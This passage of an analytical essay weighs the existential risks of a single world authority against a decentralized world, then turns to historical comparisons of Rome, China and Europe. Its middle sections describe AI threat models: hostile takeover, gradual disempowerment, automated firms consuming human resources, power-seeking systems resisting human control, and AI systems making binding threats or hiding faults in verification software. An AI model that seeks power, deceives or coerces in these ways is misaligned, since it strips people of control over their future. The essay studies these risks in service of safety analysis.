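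A second disaster might strike before people had recovered from the first. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins point out that a world struggling after a nuclear war might be unable to deflect an asteroid. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues illustrate the problem with the deadliest accident in aviation history. A terrorist attack at one airport diverted planes to another, which became so congested that planes had to taxi along the runway, and two of them collided. Even after a full recovery, people could face the same danger again, since they would probably relearn how to make nuclear weapons. Repeated catastrophes would then raise the total risk even if people could recover from most of them.

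### A range for the unrecoverable share

Nobody has measured what share of catastrophes would be unrecoverable, so any range is a judgement. For wars, pandemics and famines, the estimate can combine the chance that everyone dies, the chance that survivors never rebuild if some people live, and the chance that they end up permanently far worse off if they do rebuild.

| Outcome | Optimistic | Pessimistic |
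|---|---|---|
| Everyone dies | 0.1% | 2% |
| Survivors never rebuild | 1% | 8% |
| They rebuild, but with a permanently bad result | 1% | 6% |
| Unrecoverable share | About 2% | About 15% |

The optimistic column roughly follows Rodriguez's reasoning about survival and assumes that a lack of fuel would only delay the recovery of industry. The pessimistic column allows for the possibility that a shared cause kills every group of survivors, that resources run out, or that bad values last. A war that left 3 billion people alive would probably belong near the optimistic end. An engineered pandemic that left 800,000 people alive would probably belong near the pessimistic end or beyond it.

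These figures exclude takeovers, in which a hostile AI or a conqueror remains in control and can stop people from recovering. A takeover that results from a race between states counts as a failure of the decentralized world. Being dispersed would do little to protect survivors from an opponent who looks for them, so perhaps 60 to 100 percent of takeovers would be unrecoverable.

An optimist might think only 5 percent of civilization-scale catastrophes would be takeovers. With the low figures for everything else, the unrecoverable share is 0.05 × 0.6 + 0.95 × 0.02, or about 5 percent. A pessimist might start from Ord's estimate, reported by ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, of a one in ten chance of extinction from unaligned AI over the coming century. That is half of the worked example's 20 percent chance of failure. With the high figures for everything else, the unrecoverable share is 0.5 × 1 +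 0.5 × 0.15, or about 58 percent. This probably overstates the decentralized world's share, because Ord's estimate does not distinguish between AI that escapes from competing states and AI that fails in the hands of a would-be world authority.

A defensible range for the unrecoverable share is therefore about 5 to 60 percent, not counting gradual permanent losses. The range is wide mostly because the two sides disagree about takeovers. If both agreed that takeovers made up only 5 percent of catastrophes, the pessimist's figure would fall from 58 to about 19 percent. In the worked example, the singleton is the lesser risk only if the unrecoverable share is above 36 percent, or above 23 percent if the singleton's failures are no worse than extinction. On those figures, the danger of a takeover could justify a singleton, but the danger of wars, pandemics and famines alone would not.

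## Permanent losses that need no central authority

The permanent failures of a decentralized world discussed so far are wars and plagues that leave too few survivors, and takeovers that leave a hostile ruler. Such a world can also lose its future without a conqueror, and sometimes without anything its inhabitants would call a catastrophe. These losses also count as permanent failures if there is a step after which nobody can recover, and that step often comes well before the worst harm.

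### Extinction that any of many could cause

When a single release is enough to kill everyone, the least careful group can cause extinction however careful the others are. Suppose 1,000 laboratories and armed groups could each release something that would cause human extinction, and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of doing so in a given year, by accident or on purpose. The chance that at least one does is about 1 percent a year and about 63 percent over a century. If 990 of them gave up the ability, the risk over a century would drop to about 1 percent, but a decentralized world might have no way to make them give it up.

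Mirror bacteria are a possible example. Most molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, and all known life uses the same form of each. A mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite forms. Nobody has made one, but Adamala and colleagues warned in *Confronting risks of mirror life* (*Science*, 2024) that such bacteria might escape the immune defences of people, animals and plants, which recognize many invaders by the shape of their molecules. Viruses and other natural enemies that keep ordinary bacteria in check might also be unable to attack them. The scientists thought it would take at least a decade to create mirror bacteria, and recommended that nobody do so without strong evidence that they would be safe.

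It is uncertain whether mirror bacteria could thrive outside a laboratory, let alone kill everyone. If they could, recovery would become impossible once they were living in more places than people could sterilize, which might happen while most people were still healthy. Closing borders would not help much against bacteria in soil and water, so a world of many independent countries would be no safer than a world with only one.

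Before a release, restraint can work without a world government. Adamala, for example, had been working towards a mirror cell and gave it up. Voluntary restraint is easiest while only a few expert groups can do the work, and it becomes less reliable as the skills spread.

Human extinction would be a loss of 1, or more if other species died too. MacAskill guesses that the chance of somebody replacing humanity would fall from about 75 to 50 percent if the other mammals died out as well. Extinction would then destroy half the value of a good future instead of a quarter, a loss of 2 on the same scale, without anyone suffering afterwards.

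### Economies and states that stop needing people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how people could lose control of the world without any AI system trying to take it from them. Economies, states and cultures serve human interests partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems can't function without people. Even a dictator needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers. In the United States, consumers account for about 70 percent of spending, and about 60 percent of national output goes to pay for labour.

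If AI could do nearly all this work better and more cheaply, companies that kept people in charge would lose business to those that didn't, and states would face similar pressure from their rivals. Governments would then get most of their revenue from AI companies. Kulveit and colleagues compare such governments to oil states, which have less reason to listen to their citizens because they hardly tax them. A fully automated state would depend on people even less, because, unlike an oil state, it wouldn't need them to staff its police.

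Using one part of society to correct another can leave people more dependent on the part that makes the correction. For example, a government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. People would no longer be poor, but they would rely even more on the state, which would have less and less reason to serve them because it would no longer depend on them for revenue. Kulveit and colleagues call this "shifting the burden".

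Two outcomes are possible. In "relative disempowerment", people may be richer than ever but have little say in what happens, and most of the economy serves purposes that have nothing to do with them. In "absolute disempowerment", they struggle to get food, land or energy because AI systems can outbid them.

Neither has to be permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* distinguishes low human influence at a given time from permanent disempowerment, which also requires that people have no realistic way of ever getting their influence back. People can delegate many decisions and still be able to change the rules. Disempowerment therefore becomes permanent only when people lose their last realistic means of taking power back, which may happen long after machines begin making most decisions.

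The last means of recovery is probably revolt. Strikes stop working when employers don't need workers, and boycotts stop working when companies don't need human customers. Elections may continue, but officials could ignore the results. Once a state has automated its police and army, revolt fails for the same reasons as under a singleton, and recovery is impossible unless the machines or their commanders allow it.

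### The replies to gradual disempowerment

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that this account treats people as onlookers and includes only feedback loops that make matters worse. People have often fought technologies that threatened their livelihoods. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 partly over AI. Many of the workers now at risk are skilled professionals, who may be better at organizing. Jedlička also expects the United States, China and the European Union to adopt AI at different speeds and under different rules, which makes a "global and permanent" loss of human influence less likely.

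He is right that resistance could change the outcome, but his examples don't show that it would succeed. He acknowledges that the machine-breakers had little lasting effect, and power looms and threshing machines spread anyway. Resistance would also have to come before states automated their security forces. People who were getting richer every year might not see a reason to resist until it was too late.

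Differences between countries would help only if the more cautious ones could stay cautious. If they fell behind economically and militarily, they might abandon their rules one after another. The differences would then delay the loss of control in some countries without preventing it.

*thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, makes a narrower objection. It accepts that states may lose their reason to serve citizens whose labour they no longer need. But if AI systems do what the people in charge of them want, it is hard to see how the heads of governments and AI companies would lose power. A small group of owners, executives and officials would then rule.

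This is a good reason to doubt that every human would lose influence, though it would not comfort those who did lose it. Several small ruling groups, each with its own automated army, could be about as hard to remove as one. But such rulers could still give power back, which no ruler could do if the world's AI systems no longer answered to anyone.

Some early evidence suggests that people already hand over more judgement to AI than they should. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines disempowerment in real conversations with chatbots. It suggests that people will have to compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with AI systems alone. If these teams are more productive but their work reflects human values less well, important work could drift away from those values while people are still nominally doing it. This evidence makes the beginning of the process more plausible,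 but we can't infer much from it about whether the end would be irreversible.

The loss would depend on how people lived afterwards. Relative disempowerment on a prosperous Earth would resemble comfortable stagnation, with a loss of about 0.3, or just under 1 if a good future would otherwise have spread through space. Absolute disempowerment could end in extinction, with a loss of 1. Kulveit and colleagues compare its victims to cattle on an industrial farm, which are fed and housed for purposes the cattle don't understand. If people's lives were as bad as those of many farmed animals, the loss would be above 1.

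### Disasters with no single culprit

Andrew Critch tells a more detailed story in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). Companies begin using software to help their managers, and those that automate more make decisions faster and take business from the rest. Eventually automated companies in mining, construction, energy and manufacturing trade mostly with one another. They sell people many cheap goods, so courts and regulators can't point to any harm. By the time everyone agrees that the companies are not serving humanity, their facilities are too well defended and too important to people's basic needs to shut down. The companies then use up farmland, drinking water or oxygen that people need and machines don't.

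No particular company has to cause this, because if one refused to automate, a competitor would take its place. Critch calls such a process "robust" and "agent-agnostic" because it continues no matter which companies or governments carry out each step. He compares it to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going, and it may be easier to change the whole group's plans than to keep one member away from the restaurant.

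In one version, governments try to regulate the companies. Countries with loose rules attract them and prosper, so stricter countries have to relax their rules or lose importance. Some people ask their governments to shut the companies down, but this would mean a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them for survival. Recovery becomes impossible when people can no longer win such a war, or can't live without the companies even if they win, which happens years before anyone dies from a lack of water or air.

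This story needs either AI that is not fully faithful to its owners or owners who fail to agree among themselves, because companies whose AI did what shareholders wanted would not otherwise let the shareholders suffocate. An automated manager that understood the danger could warn the board and propose an agreement with competitors. However, a board afraid of losing business might tell the manager to stop consulting it and act faster, and every board could do this while wishing that all the others would slow down. Neither condition is far-fetched, but it is less clear that both people and their AI systems would keep failing to agree as their own deaths approached.

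Critch also describes a "flash war". Two countries each programme their defences to destroy the other completely if it attacks. One system malfunctions, reports an attack that isn't happening and starts a war that kills everyone. Putting people in charge of the final decision doesn't help if they have orders to retaliate and no information except what the faulty system reports. The point of no return is the first mistaken launch, perhaps minutes before everyone is dead, whereas a slower war would leave time for someone to propose peace.

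Carlsmith (2021) explains in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* that AI systems could together disempower humanity without any one of them dominating the world. His argument requires only that some systems seek power over people in ways nobody intended, and that their gains permanently disempower nearly all of humanity "in aggregate". For example, a hundred systems could each control a small part of the world's industry, weapons and computers. Such systems would actively resist people's efforts to regain control, whereas nuclear contamination is merely hard to clean up. Recovery would become impossible once the systems were collectively strong enough to defeat those efforts, even if they were rivals.

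Carlsmith first estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe of this kind by 2070 at about 5 percent, and in 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10 percent. Only part of that risk applies to a decentralized world, because his argument also covers cases in which one system wins. His estimate also overlaps with Ord's estimate for unaligned AI, which is already included in the pessimistic end of the range for the unrecoverable share.

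Humans could lose control of the world without a single ruler taking over. In another of Critch's stories, three automated organizations divide the Earth among themselves to avoid fighting. That world is still decentralized, but none of its powers are human. The loss would be about 1, as it would be under a singleton with the wrong values, or more if the systems' goals produced suffering.

### Competition that changes what people value

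Humanity's descendants could also survive but no longer care about anything we value. In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Bostrom imagines a future in which those who spend time on art, friendship and humour compete with those who devote all their resources to growth. If such pleasures give no advantage, the people who enjoy them could gradually disappear. He argues that under some conditions, only a globally coordinated policy could prevent this.

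In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi uses the term "evolutionary future" for a future that competition shapes in a way almost nobody would have chosen. His historical example is the spread of farming, which nobody decided on for humanity as a whole. Early farmers were less healthy and less well fed than hunter-gatherers, but they could support more people on the same land. They therefore tended to win fights over it, and hunter-gatherers had to move, die or become farmers.

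The spread of farming did not fix human life forever, because industry later changed which ways of living were competitive. Assadi describes two ways a future change could be permanent. In one, technology eventually stops advancing, so whichever practices are competitive at that point stay competitive. Rapid progress protects us from this today, because a practice that suits one level of technology may not have time to take over the world before the next level arrives. Recovery would become impossible once progress had stopped and nobody could restrain competition or safely withdraw from it.

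Competition can also cause a permanent loss by changing the values of those who might later choose to end it. Suppose digital minds do most of the world's work, and employers keep copying and modifying the most productive ones. After many generations, the minds might agree to end competition and choose their future together, but they would choose by the values competition had given them. The loss becomes permanent once those who still hold the older values have too little power to influence such an agreement. This could happen unnoticed, since the minds in power would have no reason to regret it.

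Assadi mentions an argument that groups with unusual values could compete as hard as anyone for a while, then pursue those values once they were safe from attack. A patient group that planned to build a beautiful civilization in a million years would lose little by working hard now. This is a serious objection to the idea that only mindless growth can survive. But the group would have to keep its values through a very long period of competition and know when it was safe to stop.

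An evolutionary future is inevitable only if there is no world government that restrains competition, no strong agreement among independent powers, and no advantage for defence so great that people can ignore their competitors. Assadi multiplies the chances that each will be absent. For example, if there is a 70 percent chance of no world government, a 60 percent chance of no strong agreement given that, and a 50 percent chance of no defensive advantage given both, the result is 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5, or 21 percent. This is the chance that people will be unable to choose their future, not the chance that the future will be bad, and it assumes that humanity doesn't die out or lose control to AI first.

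The loss could therefore be close to zero. Competition has helped to produce a world with much good in it. If competition produced minds without conscious experiences, as in an extreme example from Bostrom, the loss would be 1. Assadi notes that greater joy in their work, or greater fear of doing it badly, might make digital minds more productive. If fear worked better, the loss could be well above 1.

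### Threats between powerful AI systems

Actors in a free and competitive world could also cause suffering on purpose. Jesse Clifton's *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (2020), a research agenda for the Center on Long-Term Risk, examines how powerful AI systems might fail to cooperate even when conflict is bad for all of them. The worst cases involve threats. If one system cares about preventing suffering, another could threaten to cause it on a vast scale to get what it wants.

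A rational actor would rather not carry out such a threat, because it would lose something by doing so and might gain nothing. But a threat works only if the target believes it. Drawing on the political scientist James Fearon's work on war, Assadi discusses two reasons why rational rivals may fail to make a deal. Each side knows things about its own strength that it can't safely reveal, and neither can bind itself to keep its word. Suppose two countries agree that one would have a 60 percent chance of winning a war. They could split the disputed territory 60 to 40 without fighting, but the weaker country may refuse if its rival could use its larger share to demand more.

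AI might solve both problems, since systems that could inspect each other's programs might be able to prove their strength and their intentions. But systems that can make binding promises can also make binding threats. One system might commit itself to carrying out a threat automatically, while another committed itself never to give in. If each did so before learning of the other's commitment, the threat would be carried out even though both would be worse off. If neither system can undo its commitment, and the harm is vast or lasting enough to outweigh any later good, recovery becomes impossible once the second commitment takes effect.

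It may also be hard to trust a shared program. Assadi describes a 2015 contest to hide a fault in software for checking nuclear disarmament. The winning program looked harmless, but it could wrongly classify an object with very little nuclear material as a real warhead. A country could have used it to get credit for dismantling weapons it still had. Assadi doubts that future AI systems will necessarily find deception harder than we do.

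One later proposal for making threats less harmful is to give an AI a "surrogate goal", a harmless extra aim that it would protect as eagerly as its real ones. Someone making a threat would then target the surrogate, and nobody would suffer if the threat were carried out. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer showed in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (2021) that people who let AI systems bargain for them can sometimes give them instructions that leave everyone at least as well off, however the bargaining would otherwise have gone. But these methods need to be in place before a conflict, and the other side must believe that the surrogate goal is genuine.

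Most conflicts would not cause suffering on this scale, and we have no good estimate of how often powerful systems would carry out such threats. If one did, the loss could be 10 or more, because the most effective threat would be to do what the target considered worst. A singleton faces much less of this danger because, by definition, it has no equal that could threaten it.

### Three totalitarian blocs

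In *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, Orwell divides the world among three totalitarian states. They are so evenly matched that even two together could not conquer the third. They fight constantly over territory at their borders. The fighting uses up goods that might otherwise make people comfortable and gives the rulers a reason to demand obedience. Ordinary citizens never meet foreigners, so they don't know that people elsewhere live in much the same way.

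No single government rules this world, yet most of the outside pressures that could correct a bad government are gone. There is no free country to flee to and no successful society to copy. Orwell adds that rulers used to have to respect facts because they could lose a war, and a gun designed with bad arithmetic wouldn't work. That check also disappears when no country can be defeated.

Caplan thinks such a world could also endure. This fits his explanation of why communist rulers lost faith, since officials in three equally poor and frightened blocs would see no evidence that people could live better. His guesses about the probability of lasting totalitarianism leave this possibility out because they concern a single world government.

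Three regimes are still easier to escape than one. Suppose each bloc has an independent 0.1 percent chance of becoming free each year. A single world regime with the same chance would last 1,000 years on average, but the first of the three blocs would become free after about 333 years. It could then show the others a better way to live, unless they conquered it first. If the same surveillance technology kept all three regimes secure, they would be little easier to escape than one. Recovery becomes impossible when the last free society has fallen and each bloc can hold off its rivals and control its own officials.

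The loss would be about 1 if life in the blocs were like the harsh totalitarianism in the five-world example. It would be more than 1 if life there were worse than that, or if suffering counted more than happiness.

### When one independent power is enough

Defenders of a divided world can reply that someone will usually still be able to resist. The table shows how well this reply works for each route and gives rough estimates of the losses, on the totalling view, for a good future on Earth.

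| Route | Likely loss | Could one independent power prevent the permanent loss? |
|---|---|---|
| Release of a lethal organism | 1, or about 2 if possible successors die too | No, because any other power could still release it |
| Gradual disempowerment | From 0.3 to above 1 | Only if it can stay safe without automating as much as its rivals |
| Automated companies or many hostile AI systems | Usually 1 | Perhaps, but not if they ruin the air or oceans it also needs |
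| Flash war | 1 if it kills everyone | No, unless the power is one that could stop the launch |
| Competition that erodes values | From almost 0 to above 1 | Partly, if it can keep its own territory and values |
| Threats between AI systems | From a small loss to far above 1 | No, because it can't make others keep the peace |
| Totalitarian blocs | About 1, or more if life is worse than nothing | Yes, if it stays free and others can learn from it |

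The reply is strongest against totalitarianism, because a free society can survive next to an oppressive one and its success weakens the oppressor. It is weak against a lethal organism, because a thousand free and sensible countries can't make up for one careless laboratory. Adding powers also increases the number of pairs that could threaten each other, from 3 among three powers to 45 among ten.

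The gradual losses depend largely on whether defence is easier than attack. In Critch's story, countries with strict rules become unimportant. But a poor country can sometimes defend itself. Assadi points out that North Korea, with about a twentieth of South Korea's output, is hard to ignore because it has nuclear weapons and could bombard Seoul. A small country that kept people in charge might survive in the same way. If it kept a tenth of the world's resources and used them as well as a good civilization would, it would preserve something of great value, and the loss would be 0.9 instead of 1 even if everything outside it were worthless.

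The outside corrections can even make these losses worse. Competition only corrects mistakes that weaken a society, and these losses can make a society stronger at its people's expense. If the richest and strongest countries are the ones that have stopped relying on people, other countries that copy them will spread the failure.

A singleton could make some of the same mistakes, but it would have the power to slow automation or limit competition everywhere. This advantage could change the comparison in the worked example, where the expected loss is 0.075 under the singleton and about 0.024 in the decentralized world. The two would be equal if the decentralized world had an extra 5.1 percent chance of a permanent failure with a loss of 1. The extra chance needed would be about 17 percent if the loss were 0.3 and about 0.5 percent if the loss were 10, as it might be in a conflict between AI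 systems.

Decentralization therefore makes a failure recoverable only if the failure leaves some society unharmed, doesn't reward everyone for making the same mistake, and can be reversed with the unharmed society's help. Most famines, local tyrannies and bad economic policies meet these conditions. Extinction meets none of them, and the gradual losses meet them only while a society that resists can still defend itself.

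## What unified empires and divided state systems show

Long before anyone wrote about singletons, people argued about whether political division protects some societies from the mistakes of others. They mostly compared empires, such as Rome and China, with the rival states of modern Europe. None of those empires ruled the world, but history has no closer comparison between a singleton and a decentralized world.

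### Gibbon and Kant on universal rule

The English historian Edward Gibbon, in the first volume of his history of the Roman Empire (1776), compared the enemies of a Roman emperor with those of a modern king. Someone who had angered a king could escape to another country, start again and perhaps take revenge. The king also had to consider his allies' advice, his enemies and the example of other rulers. A Roman had nowhere to go, because the empire filled almost the whole world he knew and made it "a safe and dreary prison". When one Roman knight tried to flee to the Parthian Empire in the east, the authorities stopped him near Sicily. The emperor Tiberius thought such attempts so hopeless that he didn't punish him.

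Gibbon, in *General Observations on the Fall of the Roman Empire in the West* (1781), added that Rome had made the happiness of a hundred million people depend on one or two men, who might be children. Europe had twelve kingdoms, three sizeable republics and many smaller states, so some of them would probably have able rulers at any time. If each of the fifteen larger states independently had a one in two chance of a bad ruler, the chance that all fifteen had bad rulers at the same time would be about 1 in 33,000. Gibbon also argued that an invader from the steppe would have to defeat the Russians, Germans, French and British, and that even then ten thousand ships could carry the remains of European civilization to America.

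Some of Gibbon's own material supports the opposite conclusion. He thought the human race had been happiest between AD 96 and 180, when a run of capable emperors held absolute power over Rome. A single government can spread good rule as widely as bad rule. Gibbon also wrote that modern Europeans fought only "temperate and undecisive contests". Eleven years later, France went to war with Austria, and the wars that followed killed millions.

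Rome itself gained something from being divided. Gibbon argued that founding Constantinople, the eastern capital, did more to preserve the East than to ruin the West. The eastern empire outlasted the western one by almost a thousand years. Having two centres allowed one part of the empire to survive the fall of the other, although Gibbon also blamed the rivalry between the two courts for leaving the West without help.

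The German philosopher Immanuel Kant argued against a universal monarchy in the *First Supplement of the Guarantee for Perpetual Peace*, part of a 1795 essay. He wrote that laws lose force as a government's territory grows, and that such a monarchy would become a "soulless despotism" that stifled "the seeds of the good" and then fell into anarchy. He preferred separate states, even though they were always in danger of war.

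If Kant was right that the despotism would end in anarchy, it would not be permanent. He was also objecting to monarchy in particular. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* (2006), his ultimate ideal was a world republic of free and equal people.

The encyclopedia contrasts Kant with Dante, who argued in the early fourteenth century that a universal monarch would keep the peace because he would own everything and want nothing more. Gibbon's account of the emperor Commodus is a counterexample. He took power in AD 180 with no rival to remove and no enemy to punish, and still became a tyrant. Rousseau thought that only a revolution could unite Europe, and that the revolution might do more harm at once than the union would prevent for ages.

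### Why distance favours some empires and ruins others

China provides better evidence than Rome because it was unified so often. *Unified China and Divided Europe* (Ko, Koyama and Sng, 2018) counts 1,008 years between AD 0 and 1800 in which one authority ruled the land from the Mongolian steppe to the South China Sea. Europe had 37 states in AD 600 and 114 in 1300.

Ko and colleagues explain the difference mainly by where enemies came from. In their model, a continent is a line of length 1, with people spread evenly along it. Enemies can attack from one end or from both. Each state chooses where to put its capital and how large an army to have. An army has strength M at the capital, and its strength at distance t is

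M − βt²

where β measures how quickly armies weaken as they move away from their base. An army costs θM², so doubling its strength makes it four times as expensive. If a government protects too few people, they revolt.

Suppose β is 4, θ is 1 and a strength of 1 is enough to hold a frontier. If enemies threaten both ends of the continent, an empire with its capital in the middle needs an army of strength 2, which costs 4. Two states, each with its capital a quarter of the way in from its end, need armies of only 1.25 each. Together these cost about 3.1, leaving aside what the states spend against each other. If enemies threaten only one end, a single army of 1.25, based a quarter of the way in from that end, is enough. An empire can pay for it with taxes from the whole continent, while the exposed state in a divided continent can tax only half.

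China was in the second position, because its most dangerous enemies were nomads from the northern steppe. Europe faced Vikings from the north, Arabs from the south and Magyars from the east, and Charlemagne's empire broke up while his successors struggled with all three. Ko and colleagues estimate from 2,060 years of Chinese records that each additional nomadic attack per decade was associated with a long-run rise of 6.3 to 8.3 percentage points in the chance that China was unified. They tried to test whether the attacks caused unity by using records of droughts and floods, since nomads attacked more often in dry periods and less often in wet ones. This gave a larger estimate, but they warn that bad weather could also have affected unity in other ways.

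### Population swings in China and Europe

The model also predicts that an empire's population will grow faster in peacetime than that of a group of rival states, and shrink more when its defences fail. With no rivals, an empire needs only enough soldiers to prevent a revolt, so it can keep taxes low. In 1750, taxes per person were about 6 percent of the cost of bare subsistence in China and 27 percent in Europe. Rival states spend more than they would like on armies, but those armies also protect more of the continent when an outsider attacks.

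The wars fit this pattern. Europeans fought one another more often, but before 1750 China had five wars that each killed more than 5 million people, while Europe had two. Ko and colleagues note that the worst Chinese wars involved the collapse or near collapse of a whole empire, and that most victims died of hunger and disease. China's population fell by about 30 million between 1223 and 1292, around the time of the Mongol conquest. The fall of the Mongols' Yuan dynasty in the next century may have reduced it by up to another quarter. After the fall of Rome, Europe had only one continent-wide population collapse, the Black Death.

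A region that grows quickly and then crashes can have about the same average growth as one that grows slowly and steadily. A population that grows by 0.4 percent a year for two centuries and then loses a third of its people ends up about 48 percent larger than it began. One that grows steadily by 0.2 percent a year ends up about 49 percent larger. The crash may still do more lasting damage, because most technical knowledge in premodern societies existed only in people's heads, so societies gained it slowly and could lose it quickly. Ko and colleagues conjecture that repeated crashes helped to keep China from industrializing, although by one account it came very close to doing so in the fourteenth century.

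The figures are very uncertain. Official records show China's population falling from more than 50 million to 7 million in the third century, but a modern estimate puts the low point at 23 million. Many of the people missing from the records were alive in places where officials had stopped counting. China usually had more people than Europe, so its wars could more easily pass a fixed threshold of 5 million deaths. Historians may also treat the fall of one empire as a single war while listing several European wars separately.

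A bigger problem is that China had worse enemies. Of seven major waves of nomadic invasion, six reached China and only two reached Europe. Even in their model, Ko and colleagues compare an empire under severe threat with rival states under a milder one, so the prediction doesn't isolate the effect of unity. The Mongol conquest fits especially poorly, because China was divided at the time, with the Jin dynasty in the north and the Song in the south.

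Some evidence suggests that unity still mattered. The populations of China and Europe were about equally variable before AD 400, when both regions had empires, and from 400 to 600, when both were divided. The difference appeared only after China became mostly unified and Europe stayed fragmented. A protective singleton would face no threat from nomads, but it could share the empire's other weakness, because if it protected only as many people as it needed to, nobody else would have built spare defences.

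### Orders from the centre

Chinese governments also caused disasters without any invader. The first Ming emperor banned private overseas trade in 1371, partly to deal with pirates. Merchants turned to smuggling, often with the help of local officials. When the government enforced the ban more strictly in the middle of the sixteenth century, raids on the coast became much worse, and many of the raiders were Chinese traders who had lost their legal business. In 1567 the court allowed private merchants to sail from a port in Fujian. The ban had lasted almost two hundred years, though smuggling had greatly reduced the damage it did.

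The Qing dynasty went further in 1661, when it ordered people along much of the southeastern coast to move inland, often by 15 to 25 kilometres. It was fighting the followers of Zheng Chenggong, a Ming loyalist with a powerful fleet who was about to make Taiwan his base, and wanted to cut off their supplies. Soldiers burned villages and boats, and fishermen and salt workers lost their livelihoods. Nobody knows how many people died. The government let some return within a decade and the rest after it took Taiwan in 1683.

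The famine during the Great Leap Forward, Mao's campaign to rapidly industrialize and collectivize China, was by far the deadliest of these disasters. Between 16.5 and 45 million people died from 1959 to 1961, more than in any other famine in history. In an early draft of their study of its causes, Meng, Qian and Yared (2010) estimated that food production fell 13 percent in 1959. But in the final version, *The Institutional Causes of China’s Great Famine, 1959-1961* (2015), they calculate that even after the state took its share, the countryside as a whole still had almost three times the food needed to prevent mass starvation, so the food must have been very unevenly distributed.

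Meng and colleagues found that provinces where farmers grew more food per person had higher death rates, but only in the famine years. False harvest reports could have produced this pattern, so the researchers also estimated harvests from weather, growing conditions, land and population. The pattern remained. It also held across counties, where they measured the famine's severity by how many people born around that time were still alive in 1990, with fewer survivors indicating a more severe famine.

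They attribute it to how the government collected grain. Officials set each region's quota in advance from past harvests, and they took a larger share from productive regions. Suppose two regions have equal populations, and the government expects harvests of 300 and 200 kilograms per person. It wants to leave 180 per person in each, so it sets quotas of 120 and 20. Both harvests then fall by a fifth, to 240 and 160. After the government collects its quotas, the productive region has 120 kilograms per person and the poorer one has 140. If people need 125, the region with the better harvest starves, even though the two together have enough.

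Meng and colleagues estimate, in what they call a back-of-the-envelope calculation, that these inflexible quotas account for 32 to 43 percent of the deaths. This leaves room for other causes, and they cite Kung and Chen, who attribute about 16 percent to political radicalism, which led some regions to hand over more grain.

The mistake was so deadly partly because the government had banned private grain stores and markets and stopped peasants from moving away. When a communal kitchen ran out, a family could neither buy food nor leave. A small state can impose such controls too. The North Korean famine of the 1990s is commonly thought to have killed between 2 and 3 million people, about 10 percent of the population, compared with roughly 2.5 to 7 percent in China's famine. But the number of victims depends on how far the government's power extends. In today's world population, 2.5 to 7 percent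 would be about 200 to 550 million people.

In all three cases, the government that had imposed the policy also withdrew it. This suggests that a central authority can correct itself, though the Ming took almost two centuries. China also had outside help in ending the famine. In 1961 it began buying large amounts of wheat from Canada and Australia, whereas a world government would have no other country to buy from.

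### Columbus and the Ming fleets

The best-known example of the danger of central decisions comes from exploration. Between 1405 and 1433, the Ming admiral Zheng He led seven voyages through the Indian Ocean, with crews of more than 20,000 men, and reached East Africa. The court then ended the voyages, and China had no other government that could continue them. Columbus failed to win support from the king of Portugal, and his brother had no success in England or France. The Spanish monarchs also turned Columbus down at first, but changed their minds in 1492. Jared Diamond concludes in *Guns, Germs, and Steel* (1997) that one despot could halt innovation in China, while an inventor or explorer in Europe could seek support from someone else.

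If each ruler has a 30 percent chance of supporting a project, a project with one possible patron has a 30 percent chance of going ahead. With four possible patrons who decide independently, the chance is 1 − 0.7⁴, or about 76 percent.

Historians have several objections to the comparison. Zheng He's voyages followed known trade routes and were mainly meant to display Ming power and bring foreign rulers into a tributary relationship. The voyages were expensive, and the court had good reason to spend the money on defence against the Mongols. Chinese seafaring continued after the voyages ended, since private merchants kept trading in Southeast Asia, often illegally. Europeans also had more reason to look for new routes, because they wanted Asian goods that China already had or could buy nearby.

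Columbus's voyage is also a weak example of good judgement, because the experts who advised against it were right that he had badly underestimated the distance to Asia. He survived because he reached a continent unknown to Europeans, and his success led to a catastrophe for the people who lived there. Any project, good or bad, is more likely to go ahead when there are many possible patrons. Similarly, a dangerous experiment can go ahead if one government allows it, even if most would forbid it.

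### Why Europe stayed divided

If Europe's division was due to its geography, we cannot assume that future technology will preserve such division. Diamond argued that mountains, peninsulas and irregular coastlines kept Europe divided. The economic historian Philip Hoffman objected that China is more mountainous than Europe, and that no natural barrier separates France from Germany.

*The Fractured-Land Hypothesis* (Fernández-Villaverde, Koyama and colleagues, 2023) tested the idea with a simulation on a map divided into small hexagonal cells with realistic terrain and farmland. States fought their neighbours for cells, and conquered areas could break away. The terrain alone was enough to produce a divided Europe and a unified China, but a core of productive farmland in northern China could produce the same result without it. Geography could therefore explain the difference, but the simulation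 does not establish that it does.

The historian Walter Scheidel notes in *Escape from Rome* (2019) that Rome at its height ruled roughly four-fifths of Europe's people, while no later empire ruled much more than a fifth for long. He finds that small changes to history would rarely have been enough for later powers, including Charlemagne's heirs, the Mongols and the Habsburgs, to rebuild something like Rome. He also argues that competition among Europe's states, and among rulers, churches, cities and nobles within them, made modern economic growth possible, though it led to terrible wars and conquests.

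Political division cannot have been enough to cause that growth, since India was divided for long periods and did not industrialize first. It is hard to say what else was necessary, because there is only one Europe and one China to compare, and they also differed in religion, coal, overseas colonies and luck.

The dispute matters less for a modern singleton than it might seem, because better transport weakens the advantage of small states. In the numerical example above, two states needed about 3.1 to defend both ends of the continent, while an empire needed 4. If β fell from 4 to 0.4, the empire would need about 1.2 and the two states about 2.1. Missiles, aircraft and instant communication have greatly reduced β. Distance made it hard to rule all of Europe from one capital, but it might not stop a world government from keeping control of distant provinces.

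### The price of division

Gibbon's favorable picture of rival states leaves out most of the harm they did to each other. During the Warring States period, from 475 to 221 BC, several Chinese kingdoms fought with increasingly large armies until Qin conquered the rest. Ancient historians claim that Qin killed some 400,000 men after a battle in 260 BC, though the number is probably exaggerated. Unification offered an escape from these wars, but Qin's empire fell apart in civil war after only 15 years, and the Han dynasty then created a lasting one.

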